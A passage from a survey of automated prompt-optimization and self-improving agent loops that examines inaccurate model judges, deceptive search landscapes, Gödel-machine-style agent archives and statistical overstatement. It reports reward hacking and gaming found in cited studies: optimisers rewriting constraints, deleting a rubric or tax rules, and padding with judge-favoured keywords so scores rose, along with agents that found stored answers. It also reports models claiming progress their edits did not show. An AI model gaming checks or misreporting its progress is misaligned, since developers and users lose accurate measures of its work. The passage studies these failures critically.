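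*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) used a newer editor, GPT-5, to revise 148 prompts so that GPT-4o's replies would pass automated checks, such as a minimum length. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A reply that follows the new prompt will pass, but the user never asked for that restriction. Other revisions banned words that the user had allowed.

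A model judge flagged such gaming in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so some of the flags were probably false alarms. The flags apply to the prompts and don't measure how much worse the replies became. Asking for a few extra sentences may be sensible if the model counts badly.

A score can also omit the number of tokens an agent uses. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to revise the prompts of a research agent that ran on GPT-5.4. The score covered answer correctness and citation quality, and it rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks. But in a small check on six questions, the agent used about 32% more tokens with the revised prompts. A user may consider better citations worth the extra tokens, but can't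 judge that from the score alone.

### Essays that improved mainly for the judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model judge with human raters who used the same rubric. One model both judged and revised college application essays over five rounds. It scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, which it then used to revise the essay. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

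Three people then rated each version for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. No rater saw two versions from the same run. A second copy of the judge also scored each version without seeing the earlier drafts or comments. The researchers say theirs was the first study to find such a gap on the main goal between a model judge and human raters using the same rubric. Because they shared a rubric, the gap suggests an inaccurate scorer rather than a missing criterion.

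With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks, but the judge rated the revised essays much higher than the people did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the judge's stayed high. The human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their ratings for the other qualities levelled off after one round or declined towards the end.

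In one of the published runs, the judge raised its marks after only small changes to an essay about leading a school choral team. The judge first criticised the essay for lacking vivid sensory descriptions. The writer mostly paraphrased it, changing wind that "was howling so loudly" to wind that "howled loudly". The judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the mark for detail from 5 to 8. In the next round, the writer changed a few more words and added two sentences about what the experience had taught, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The following version was identical, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7.

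Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that the writer and judge exploit the same weaknesses because they are the same model. But the judge that didn't see the history was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The history may have inflated the scores, if a judge that had asked for more depth gave credit to anything that looked like a response. But then scores should also have been inflated in the mixed settings, where the judge also saw earlier feedback. With only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap there.

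The problem was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ratings, but the human ratings also rose in the later rounds. The size of GPT-3.5's gap is therefore a poor guide to current models. More recent evidence of inaccurate judges comes from other tasks.

### An empty rubric that raised the score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that revised prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. All the models came from one family released in 2026. The report collects incidents from systems that outsiders can't inspect, and its results come from single runs, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

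In one early loop, an optimiser revised the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The score was the average distance between the model's ratings and those of human experts. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the model returned prose without ratings. The program that read its answers entered a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the acceptance rule selected the placeholder as the best version. A person found the fault in a later audit.

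For example, suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.5, although it never rates a worse program above a better one. A judge that always gives a 3 has an average error of only 0.5 but can't distinguish any of the programs. The judge's main purpose is to tell better programs from worse ones, which average error doesn't measure. The ban on "unknown" in the logic puzzles similarly raised accuracy by giving up the less common cases.

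In another incident, the scorer was inaccurate. A judge assessed whether an agent had given sound reasons for its findings, but it favoured certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard opening full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve. A human reader applying the same criterion would presumably not have given credit for the added words.

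The fault can also lie in the labels. A data-processing error marked some unlawful contract clauses as acceptable, including one that lacked required tax terms. The agent correctly reported the missing terms, and the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job. (In some other runs, agents found stored answers and scored well above their real ability.)

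Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge's overall ratings matched those of senior engineers in 12 cases (80%). On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched the labels in only 28 (51.9%). If the first 12 matches held in the full test, the judge's ratings matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39 directories (41%).

The drop suggests that Wahi had fitted the prompt too closely to the small set, but the labels also came from different sources. People had rated only the 15 directories. Another model, which Wahi had tuned to match the human ratings to within 0.3 points on average, had labelled the other 39, so some of the disagreement could come from that model's errors. The result is good evidence that 80% was too optimistic, but it doesn't show how often the judge would agree with people on new code.

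### What can more data repair?

Some scoring errors don't need to be corrected. For example, if a judge gives every draft half a point too much, the error cancels when the acceptance rule compares two drafts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses such a constant error to show that a scorer can give every draft the wrong score and still rank the drafts perfectly.

The scorer's error has to stay constant for drafts to be compared fairly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that judges differ greatly in severity and that providers sometimes change a model without notice. If that happens during a run, a new draft may score higher only because the new judge is more lenient. The developer would have to rescore the old draft with the new judge.

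A judge can also rank drafts correctly but exaggerate the differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rater largely agreed on which versions of some code were better, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as the gap between the human's. With only 20 pairs and one rater, either could be wrong about the size. Such exaggeration matters when a score combines several criteria. Suppose a revision improves one criterion by 1 point and lowers another by 2. If the judge exaggerates the gain to 2.8 and measures the loss correctly, the combined score rises by 0.8 even though the true total falls by 1.

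More data does reduce random error. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the chosen prompts gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection but only 0.079 on the 500 new ones. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to selecting prompts whose noisy scores were high by chance. Testing on 500 tasks gave a much better estimate of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107.

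Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of draft. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using its own judgements as the reward. The judge saw each answer but not the correct solution. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. This experiment changed the model's parameters, but a loop that revises text can favour the same kind of error by keeping whatever the judge accepts.

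Adding more judges helped only a little. When judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. A reward based on the correct answers didn't inflate the judge's pass rate. Zhou also had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.

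The damage also depends on how many answers are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The difference between its pass rate and the true accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - ar \le 1-a.$$

When the model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by at most 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. Accuracy was low because the model answered without writing out its reasoning. When it could reason in full, its accuracy before training was about 84% on a related test set, which limited the gap to about 16 points. The measured gap after training was 9 points.

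New human labels can reveal a consistent error and help a developer correct it, but finding the error doesn't guarantee a fix. For example, Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released some of its memory, while a human expert gave it 1. Four rewrites of the rubric left agreement at or below the original 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9%, a gain of just three directories over the original prompt, only after Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score.

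More data of the same kind can't fix a scorer that leaves out part of the goal. With ten times as many replies, the refund company would measure completeness more precisely but still wouldn't measure clarity. For that, it would need a new kind of data, such as customers' ratings of how easy the replies are to understand. Similarly, Lumer and colleagues learned more about the agent's running cost from six questions with a token count than they could have from 500 citation scores.

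A developer can look for both faults by asking people to mark an early draft and a late one with the scorer's rubric, then say which they prefer overall. If their marks differ from the scorer's, the scorer is probably inaccurate. If their marks match but they still prefer the early draft, the rubric is probably missing something or weights its criteria wrongly.

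## Can an improvement now make later improvement harder?

In the earlier example with $x$ and $y$, an acceptance rule blocked the good route even though it measured the whole goal correctly. Judging drafts only by their current score is even riskier when the draft is an agent's own instructions or program, because these also affect how well the agent makes the next revision. A change can help with current tasks but leave the agent less able to improve.

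Suppose a coding agent solves 20% of its test tasks and can edit its own program. It considers two changes.

| Change | Score right after the change | Best score after ten more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Add special rules for the most common failures | 26% | 30% |
| Replace the tool that rewrites whole files with one that edits single lines | 18% | 50% |

The rules help at once, but they make the program longer and harder to edit. The new tool causes some mistakes at first, then makes every later revision easier. If $V_R(x)$ is the best score the loop can expect to reach from draft $x$ in $R$ more rounds, the rules $x'$ and the tool $x''$ satisfy

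$$S(x') > S(x'') \quad \text{but} \quad V_R(x') < V_R(x'').$$

Feedback that recommends the rules is locally meaningful, and validated acceptance would keep the rules and reject the tool.

Chen and colleagues note in their survey of self-improving systems that a refined answer disappears when the episode ends, but changes to an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model) accumulate indefinitely. They also cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. A bad trade-off in such code can therefore affect many later changes.

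### A maze in which getting closer leads away

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs by random variation and selection, call a problem *deceptive* if following the score leads the search away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

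The main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, which could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks, and the usual score rewarded robots for finishing closer to the goal. Some dead ends ran close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot partway along the correct route.

The alternative, *novelty search*, ignored the distance to the goal. It rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished. If $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar earlier results, the novelty of $x$ is

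$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The search kept an archive of the most novel results, so once enough robots had finished in a dead end, only those that finished elsewhere earned a high reward.

| Maze | Selected by distance to the goal | Selected by novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
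| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, while the distance score took about 56,000. On the hard maze, the distance score was no more useful than random selection, although it correctly measured how close each robot was to the goal.

The last row shows when novelty stops helping. With two walls gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and always finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. A loop that rewarded new wording in prompts could fail the same way, since a model can rephrase a prompt endlessly without changing what it does.

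In another version, Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for finishing at an unusual distance from the goal instead of in an unusual place. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did worse than ordinary novelty search because two robots at the same distance from the goal can be in different parts of the maze. Similarly, two prompts with 60% accuracy may fail on different questions and offer different starting points for revision.

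The maze experiment used only random changes and a score, with no critic. A comment such as "this is a dead end, so turn back" could lead a robot out without any search for novelty. The result is therefore a reason for caution about selecting drafts by their current score, but it doesn't show that written feedback would fail in the same maze.

*How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* (Risi, Stanley and colleagues, 2009) studied a case closer to self-improvement, in which evolved networks could learn during their lifetime. If learning helps only slightly at first, evolution can raise the score more easily without it, so the evolved networks tend not to learn. Similarly, a coding agent may gain more from a few extra rules than from its first clumsy attempt at a better editing tool.

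### An archive of weaker ancestors

In theory, a program could avoid these traps by proving that a change is worthwhile before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program in *Goedel Machines* and argued that its self-rewrites would be globally optimal, within the limits of what any formal system can prove. But nobody can give such proofs for most changes to a real agent. For example, a testing tool that suits one project may confuse the agent in another.

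Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps:

1. A script picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores or few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
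3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The script tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Only the code around the agents' language model changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The best agent's ancestors had added finer editing tools, several attempts per task and a step that chose the best one.

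In this agent's lineage, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet the line later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both weaker agents. This doesn't prove that the declines were necessary. The parents might have led to the same result another way, and because the tests are noisy, some of the apparent decline could be chance.

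Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so it always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. This version did worse on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, and later improvements became harder after one bad change.

However, this ablation compares the archive only with naive acceptance. A loop that always returned to the best agent so far would be a fairer comparison for testing whether weaker ancestors help, because it would also discard bad changes. The ablation therefore shows that losing good agents hurts performance, but not how much of the gain came from keeping poor ones.

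A second ablation kept the archive but had the original agent make every modification. The agents improved at first, but the gains quickly tapered off. This is better evidence that some accepted changes made later changes easier, because the ablation differed from the full system in whether improved agents could make modifications.

The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selecting agents on so few tasks probably inflated the gain there, as it did for the research agent's prompts in the experiment by Lumer and colleagues.

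Even so, the changes also helped on another benchmark and with another model. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same Claude 3.7 model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at revising itself, since both are coding tasks. That link is weaker in other fields. For example, an agent could get better at reviewing essays without getting better at editing its own program. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies another limit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which turns test logs into instructions for the next change using a procedure that was designed for coding benchmarks and that agents can't revise. *Hyperagents* lets agents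 change this procedure too.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine can build on weaker agents, but it still uses each agent's own score to decide how often to do so. Wenyi Wang and colleagues addressed this reliance on an agent's own score in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their system as targeting the mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement.

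The new system evaluates an agent by the combined results of its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is called *clade-level metaproductivity*. The following invented example shows how it can reverse a choice.

| Tasks solved | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 24 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| First child | 18 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Second child | 15 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
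| Whole clade | 57 of 180 (32%) | 75 of 180 (42%) |

Agent A scores higher than Agent B, but both of A's children are worse than A, while both of B's children are better than B. A loop that selected agents only by their own scores would build on A, even though the clade's results favour B.

The system sometimes builds on a clade that doesn't have the best average, because a small number of tests can be misleading. It chooses by *Thompson sampling*. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from a Beta distribution based on the results so far, then builds on the clade with the highest draw. With the numbers above, it would choose A about one time in 40. With only a few tests per agent, the distributions would overlap more and it would choose A more often.

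*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true metaproductivity of every agent could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a loop has to estimate metaproductivity from an agent's existing descendants. A new agent has none, so the loop has to spend several rounds on it before there is evidence of whether it was worth building on. The method also misses anything its benchmark doesn't test, which could include security.

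*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that earlier work focused more on the archive and the choice of agents than on the evidence behind each edit. Its system compares several agents' attempts at the same task and looks for habits worth passing on. An ancestor that scored poorly overall could still contribute a good method for one kind of problem.

### When the model decides what counts as better

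The systems above measure agents with fixed tests. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models define improvement for themselves. Six models each began with an empty system prompt, the instructions that apply to a whole conversation. Each model could write a new version, try it in test conversations, then accept it, reject it or declare the work finished. Every later round started from the last accepted prompt and a message from the previous round.

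In each run, the model was told to become better, told to become happier, or given no goal. Each model did three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54, and most runs were limited to 20 rounds. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal, but in only 7 of the 18 where the goal was to become better. This varied even more between models than between instructions.

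To see whether the accepted edits had any effect, Stroganov took a sample from the runs aimed at becoming better. The same model answered a test question with the old prompt and with the new one, then compared the two unlabeled answers once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, Stroganov counted the result as no reliable difference. The last column below excludes comparisons with the empty starting prompt.

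| Model | Runs declared finished | Drafts rejected | New prompt better, worse, no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 2, 1, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 0, 1, 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4, 3, 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3, 6, 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0, 0, 19 |

Stroganov let one run continue for 101 rounds, and GPT-4o still didn't declare it finished. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in a typical round. In round 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 made smaller edits. In one round it added "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward.

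GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400 in the runs aimed at becoming better. The judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers produced by the previous prompt. This is the closest example in the study of improvements hindering later ones, but the evidence is thin. Six losses and three wins could easily be chance, and GPT-5.1's first prompt had already lost both of its comparisons with no prompt.

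The result for GPT-4o is also ambiguous. Its edits may have had no meaningful effect, which would be consistent with the wording changes. But a judge that always prefers the first answer, or always the second, would produce the same 19 ties even if the prompts differed in quality. Using a different model as the judge could help distinguish these explanations.

Each model judged its own answers, with no outside measure of quality, so the study can't establish whether any model became better or worse at real tasks. It does show that the models' confidence was unreliable. In 631 notes and explanations, no model considered that a difference between two prompts might be random, or repeated a test to check. A loop that relies on such reports can continue without evidence of progress, as can one that relies on the judge that raised an essay's marks after trivial edits.

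Stopping early doesn't prove success either, as the stuck programs in the repair experiments showed. The two Claude models tested more conversations per round and rejected most of their drafts, which may have kept useless changes out. But they accepted so few edits after the first prompt that we can learn almost nothing about those edits from the comparison.

The content of the prompts was partly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in the first or final prompts of most runs for every model. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped every word for at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). Losing those words may not have changed the model's behaviour, since its training may already have covered the value, and keeping the word "honest" in a prompt doesn't guarantee honest answers.

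### Can a loop measure its own drift?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect unwanted change during revision automatically. Their Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change in the model's output, with weights learned from human labels:

- meaning (0.38)
- the statistical distribution of the output (0.29)
- structure and format (0.21)
- vocabulary (0.12)

The loop stops if the index exceeds 0.44, if the output breaks all its constraints, if the risk of losing earlier gains gets too high, or if quality barely changes for three rounds.

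The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks from benchmarks for code, school mathematics and truthful answers. Each task ran for up to 20 rounds.

| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

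Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all the violations, 91 of which involved invented claims. Yet its average drift index was only slightly higher than for code and mathematics, and well below the limit. The problem was clear from the separate constraint checks but hardly affected the average index. Any index based on how much a text changes has this weakness, because a small edit can insert a false claim and a large one can remove it.

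Sahoo and colleagues set the limits using only three rounds per task, although the main runs could last 20. The calibration therefore had no examples of late drift, which is the most important kind to detect in a long-running loop. The paper also contradicts itself on the share of tasks that converged (27.5% in one place, 91.5% in another) and on the size of the calibration set (six tasks in one place, 18 in another). Its results need replication before a developer relies on the limit of 0.44.

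A low drift index also wouldn't show that a draft is still easy to improve. To measure that, a developer could save early and late versions of an agent, let both continue for the same number of rounds on the same new tasks, and compare how much each gains. If the late version starts with a higher score but gains less, it may have become harder to improve, or it may have less left to gain. If the early version overtakes it, some of the accepted changes have probably made later improvement harder.

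## Which changes to the loop help, and what do they cost?

A developer can change the feedback, the edit, the acceptance rule or the choice of which draft to revise next. Changing one of these rarely fixes a failure in another. For example, a stricter acceptance rule can protect working code, but it gives the model no new information about a bug it can't fix.

### A target output for each model call

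When several model calls produce an answer together, the critic can detect that the final answer is wrong but not which call caused the error. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems*, address this by working out what each call should have produced. Their system runs up to four calls in parallel, then a final call that combines their outputs.

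Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born. One call names the wrong director, and the final call gives that person's birthplace. The correct birthplace becomes the target for the final call. A model then looks for a small change to the final call's input that would lead to the target, such as a different director's name. That name becomes the earlier call's target, and an editor revises the earlier call's prompt to bring its output closer. In symbols, the model tries to find

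$$\hat{I} = \arg\min_{I}\big[\ell(M(I), \hat{O}) + \lambda\,\ell(I, I_0)\big],$$

where $M$ is the final call with its current prompt, $\hat{O}$ its target, $I_0$ its original input and $\ell$ a measure of mismatch. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new input closer to the old one.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between the system's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, under four assumptions:

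- The effect of each new edit on the model's internal representation of its input shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.
- That representation never shrinks towards zero.
- The loss changes smoothly.
- The targets fit together, so that if the earlier calls reach theirs, the final call reaches its own.

The proof also requires the editor's prompts to be almost identical to the best possible ones, and it simplifies each call to a single network layer that handles one token.

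The first three assumptions imply only that the loss changes less and less, which would also be true of a loop stuck on a wrong answer. The link between local targets and the overall goal comes from the fourth assumption and the near-perfect editor. If the final call ignored the director's name, correcting the name wouldn't help. The loop also revises the final call's prompt in the same round, although the targets suit the old prompt.

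The researchers compared the method with GEPA, the evolutionary method, using GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | GEPA, score | Target outputs, score | GEPA, model calls | Target outputs, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (F1) | 0.770 | 0.800 | 1,080 | 2,122 |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 0.641 | 0.669 | 1,807 | 747 |
| Predicting survey answers (error, lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.107 | 12,700 | 1,639 |

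On the first task, each call also had about four times as many input tokens, so the number of calls understates the computation used. The finished system also used three times as many input tokens per question as GEPA's, so part of its lead could come from doing more computation for each answer. Zhu and colleagues tested only systems with one layer of calls before the final one. In a deeper system, a call that feeds several others could receive several targets, which might conflict.

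### Editing part of a prompt

An editor that is allowed to rewrite a whole prompt can lose instructions unrelated to the feedback. To limit this, *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) adds a step before each rewrite in which a model marks the parts of the prompt that need to change. Each mark can cover at most five words.

They added this step to three existing methods, including ProTeGi. GPT-4o revised the prompts and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Accuracy improved by an average of 1.5 points on school mathematics and 2.3 points on 27 reasoning tasks. With the added step, ProTeGi found its best mathematics prompt after two rounds instead of four, but another method took four rounds instead of 2.5.

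The marks show the editor where to work without limiting how much it adds. In one example, the five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" grew to 19 words. Marking probably helps more with long prompts. It raised performance by 6% on an 8,000-token prompt for choosing a tool for each user request. Jain and Chowdhary argue that a developer can revise the instructions for one tool without harming the others, but performance on one tool could still fall while overall performance improves. They also report that some prompts overfitted, scoring close to 99% on the examples used for development.

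*Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) divides the prompt into five fixed sections: role, context, task, constraints and output format. A critic suggests an improvement for each section separately, an editor adds the suggestions, and another model call then removes repetition.

| Model and test | Unrevised prompt | TextGrad | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, science questions | 75.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% |
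| Mistral 7B, science questions | 70.7% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, questions from many subjects | 57.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |
| Mistral 7B, questions from many subjects | 53.8% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

The Mistral gains could be partly chance, since they were measured on 1,172 science questions and 1,400 questions from many subjects. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gains came from the separate sections or from removing repetition. Each critic receives the other sections as they were before the round, so two revised sections can still conflict. The loop has no check to reject the resulting prompt, and Sharma and Henley leave automatic validation to future work.

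All five sections serve a single criterion, accuracy, so the experiment doesn't address the problem Darshan and Divekar found when they combined separately tuned instructions for four criteria.

### Smaller edits as more cases pass

A draft that fails nearly everywhere may need a complete rewrite, but the same rewrite could ruin a draft that mostly works. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the size of each edit according to the share of cases the program passes. The paper tests this on programs for problems such as planning routes and scheduling crews. A program passes a case if it finishes in time and its solution breaks no rule. In two runs of earlier methods, one large revision took a program from passing all five cases to passing none.

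| Scope | Example of when it applies | What the editor may change |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 of 5 cases passes | Anything, including the whole algorithm |
| Moderate | 2 of 5 pass | Mainly decision rules; the algorithm only if it doesn't suit the problem |
| Conservative | 4 of 5 pass | Numerical settings and a few specific rules |
| Protected | All pass | Settings only, and only for a clear benefit |

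The system also shortens the feedback. Of nearly 70,000 failure records, 95.6% matched the pattern of another failure in the same test, so the system groups similar failures and shows the editor a representative case from each group.

The researchers tested each change alone and both together to separate their effects. The overall score combines solution quality with the share of new cases solved. The survival rate reflects whether programs continued to pass after later revisions.

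| Controls | Overall score | Survival rate | Tokens used before convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 40.0% | 19,897 |
| Representative failures only | 69.0 | 46.6% | 16,335 |
| Edit scope only | 76.4 | 92.3% | 14,804 |
| Both | 78.2 | 93.0% | 11,270 |

Some of the rise in survival was almost guaranteed, because the editor was told to leave a fully passing program nearly unchanged. But that instruction didn't guarantee the nine-point gain on new cases that scope control alone produced.

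Small edits weren't always better. In a separate test, the adaptive scope scored 72.8, compared with 69.1 when every edit could be broad and 65.4 when every edit had to be conservative. One program that passed only one of five cases needed a new algorithm, which a loop limited to small edits would have ruled out, and it passed all five after the replacement.

The protected scope depends on whether solutions are valid, not on how good they are. If a route planner produces routes that reach every customer but are needlessly long, all its cases pass, and the scope then rules out a new algorithm that could shorten them.

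### STEVE's test for old successes

Limits on editing reduce the risk of a regression, but only a test can show whether one has happened. *STEVE* tests each rewrite on two kinds of examples. One set contains four examples that the current prompt gets wrong, which also supply the feedback. The other contains 20 examples drawn at random from those that the original prompt got right. If $I$ is the improvement on the failures and $R$ the loss on the old successes, the loop accepts the best of three rewrites only if

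$$I > \lambda_t R, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1\,t.$$

Suppose a rewrite fixes one of the four failures, so $I$ is 0.25. In the first round, when $t$ is 0, the rule accepts the rewrite even if it breaks three of the 20 old successes, since $1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.225$, which is less than 0.25. By the twelfth round, $\lambda_t$ is 2.6 and the rule accepts the rewrite only if it breaks at most one.

The rule doesn't account for how common failures are. If a prompt answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, a revision changes its accuracy by roughly $(1-p)I - pR$, so the break-even weight on $R$ is $p/(1-p)$. This weight is 1.5 for a prompt with 60% accuracy but 4 for one with 80%. At 80%, a revision that fixes a quarter of the failures and breaks 15% of the successes gains 5 points and loses 12. STEVE would accept that revision in the first round, though validation on a separate set at the end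 of the run can still select an earlier prompt.

The set of old successes also never grows. If the loop solves a new type of question in round three, the acceptance test does not specifically protect that gain in round seven.

Even so, the test improved results. Without it, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.1% on school mathematics, from 93.2% to 91.5% on yes-or-no questions and from 95.7% to 92.2% on counting objects. But too much caution reduced accuracy on the counting task, to 88.3% when the penalty rose by 1.0 per round instead of 0.1.

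These figures come from test sets of 100 questions, and some of the variation looks like noise. Accuracy on counting was 92.0% when each round checked five old successes, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. There is no obvious reason why checking 40 should do worse than checking 20. In a later comparison with GPT-5.4 as critic and editor, STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard reasoning tasks, but by only 0.5 points on 800 coding problems.

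### When the best score is mostly luck

Decisions based on a small test are unreliable, and choosing the highest of several scores makes them less reliable still. For example, a loop might test four rewrites on 16 questions.

| Draft | True accuracy | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Current draft | 70% | 11 |
| Rewrite A | 66% | 12 |
| Rewrite B | 68% | 14 |
| Rewrite C | 70% | 10 |
| Rewrite D | 73% | 11 |

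The loop accepts B and reports a gain of 19 points, although B is actually two points worse than the current draft. Later drafts must then beat B's lucky score. Suppose the next rewrite has a true accuracy of 78%. It needs at least 15 correct answers to replace B, and if its luck is independent of B's, it has only about a 10% chance of getting them, so the loop will probably keep B.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the average overstatement. Let $s$ be the spread of the rewrites' true accuracies and $e$ the random error specific to each score. On new test questions, the gain of the best-scoring rewrite is too high by an average of

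$$(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. The constant $\kappa_K$ depends on the number of rewrites and is about 1.03 for four. If $s$ is 5 points and $e$ is 10, the overstatement is about 9 points. With 16 times as many questions, $e$ falls to 2.5 points and the overstatement to about 1.

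To test this on real loops, the researchers had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the researchers measured true performance on a separate set of 600 examples. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 examples to choose among rewrites, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. On the bank messages, the score from 16 examples rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

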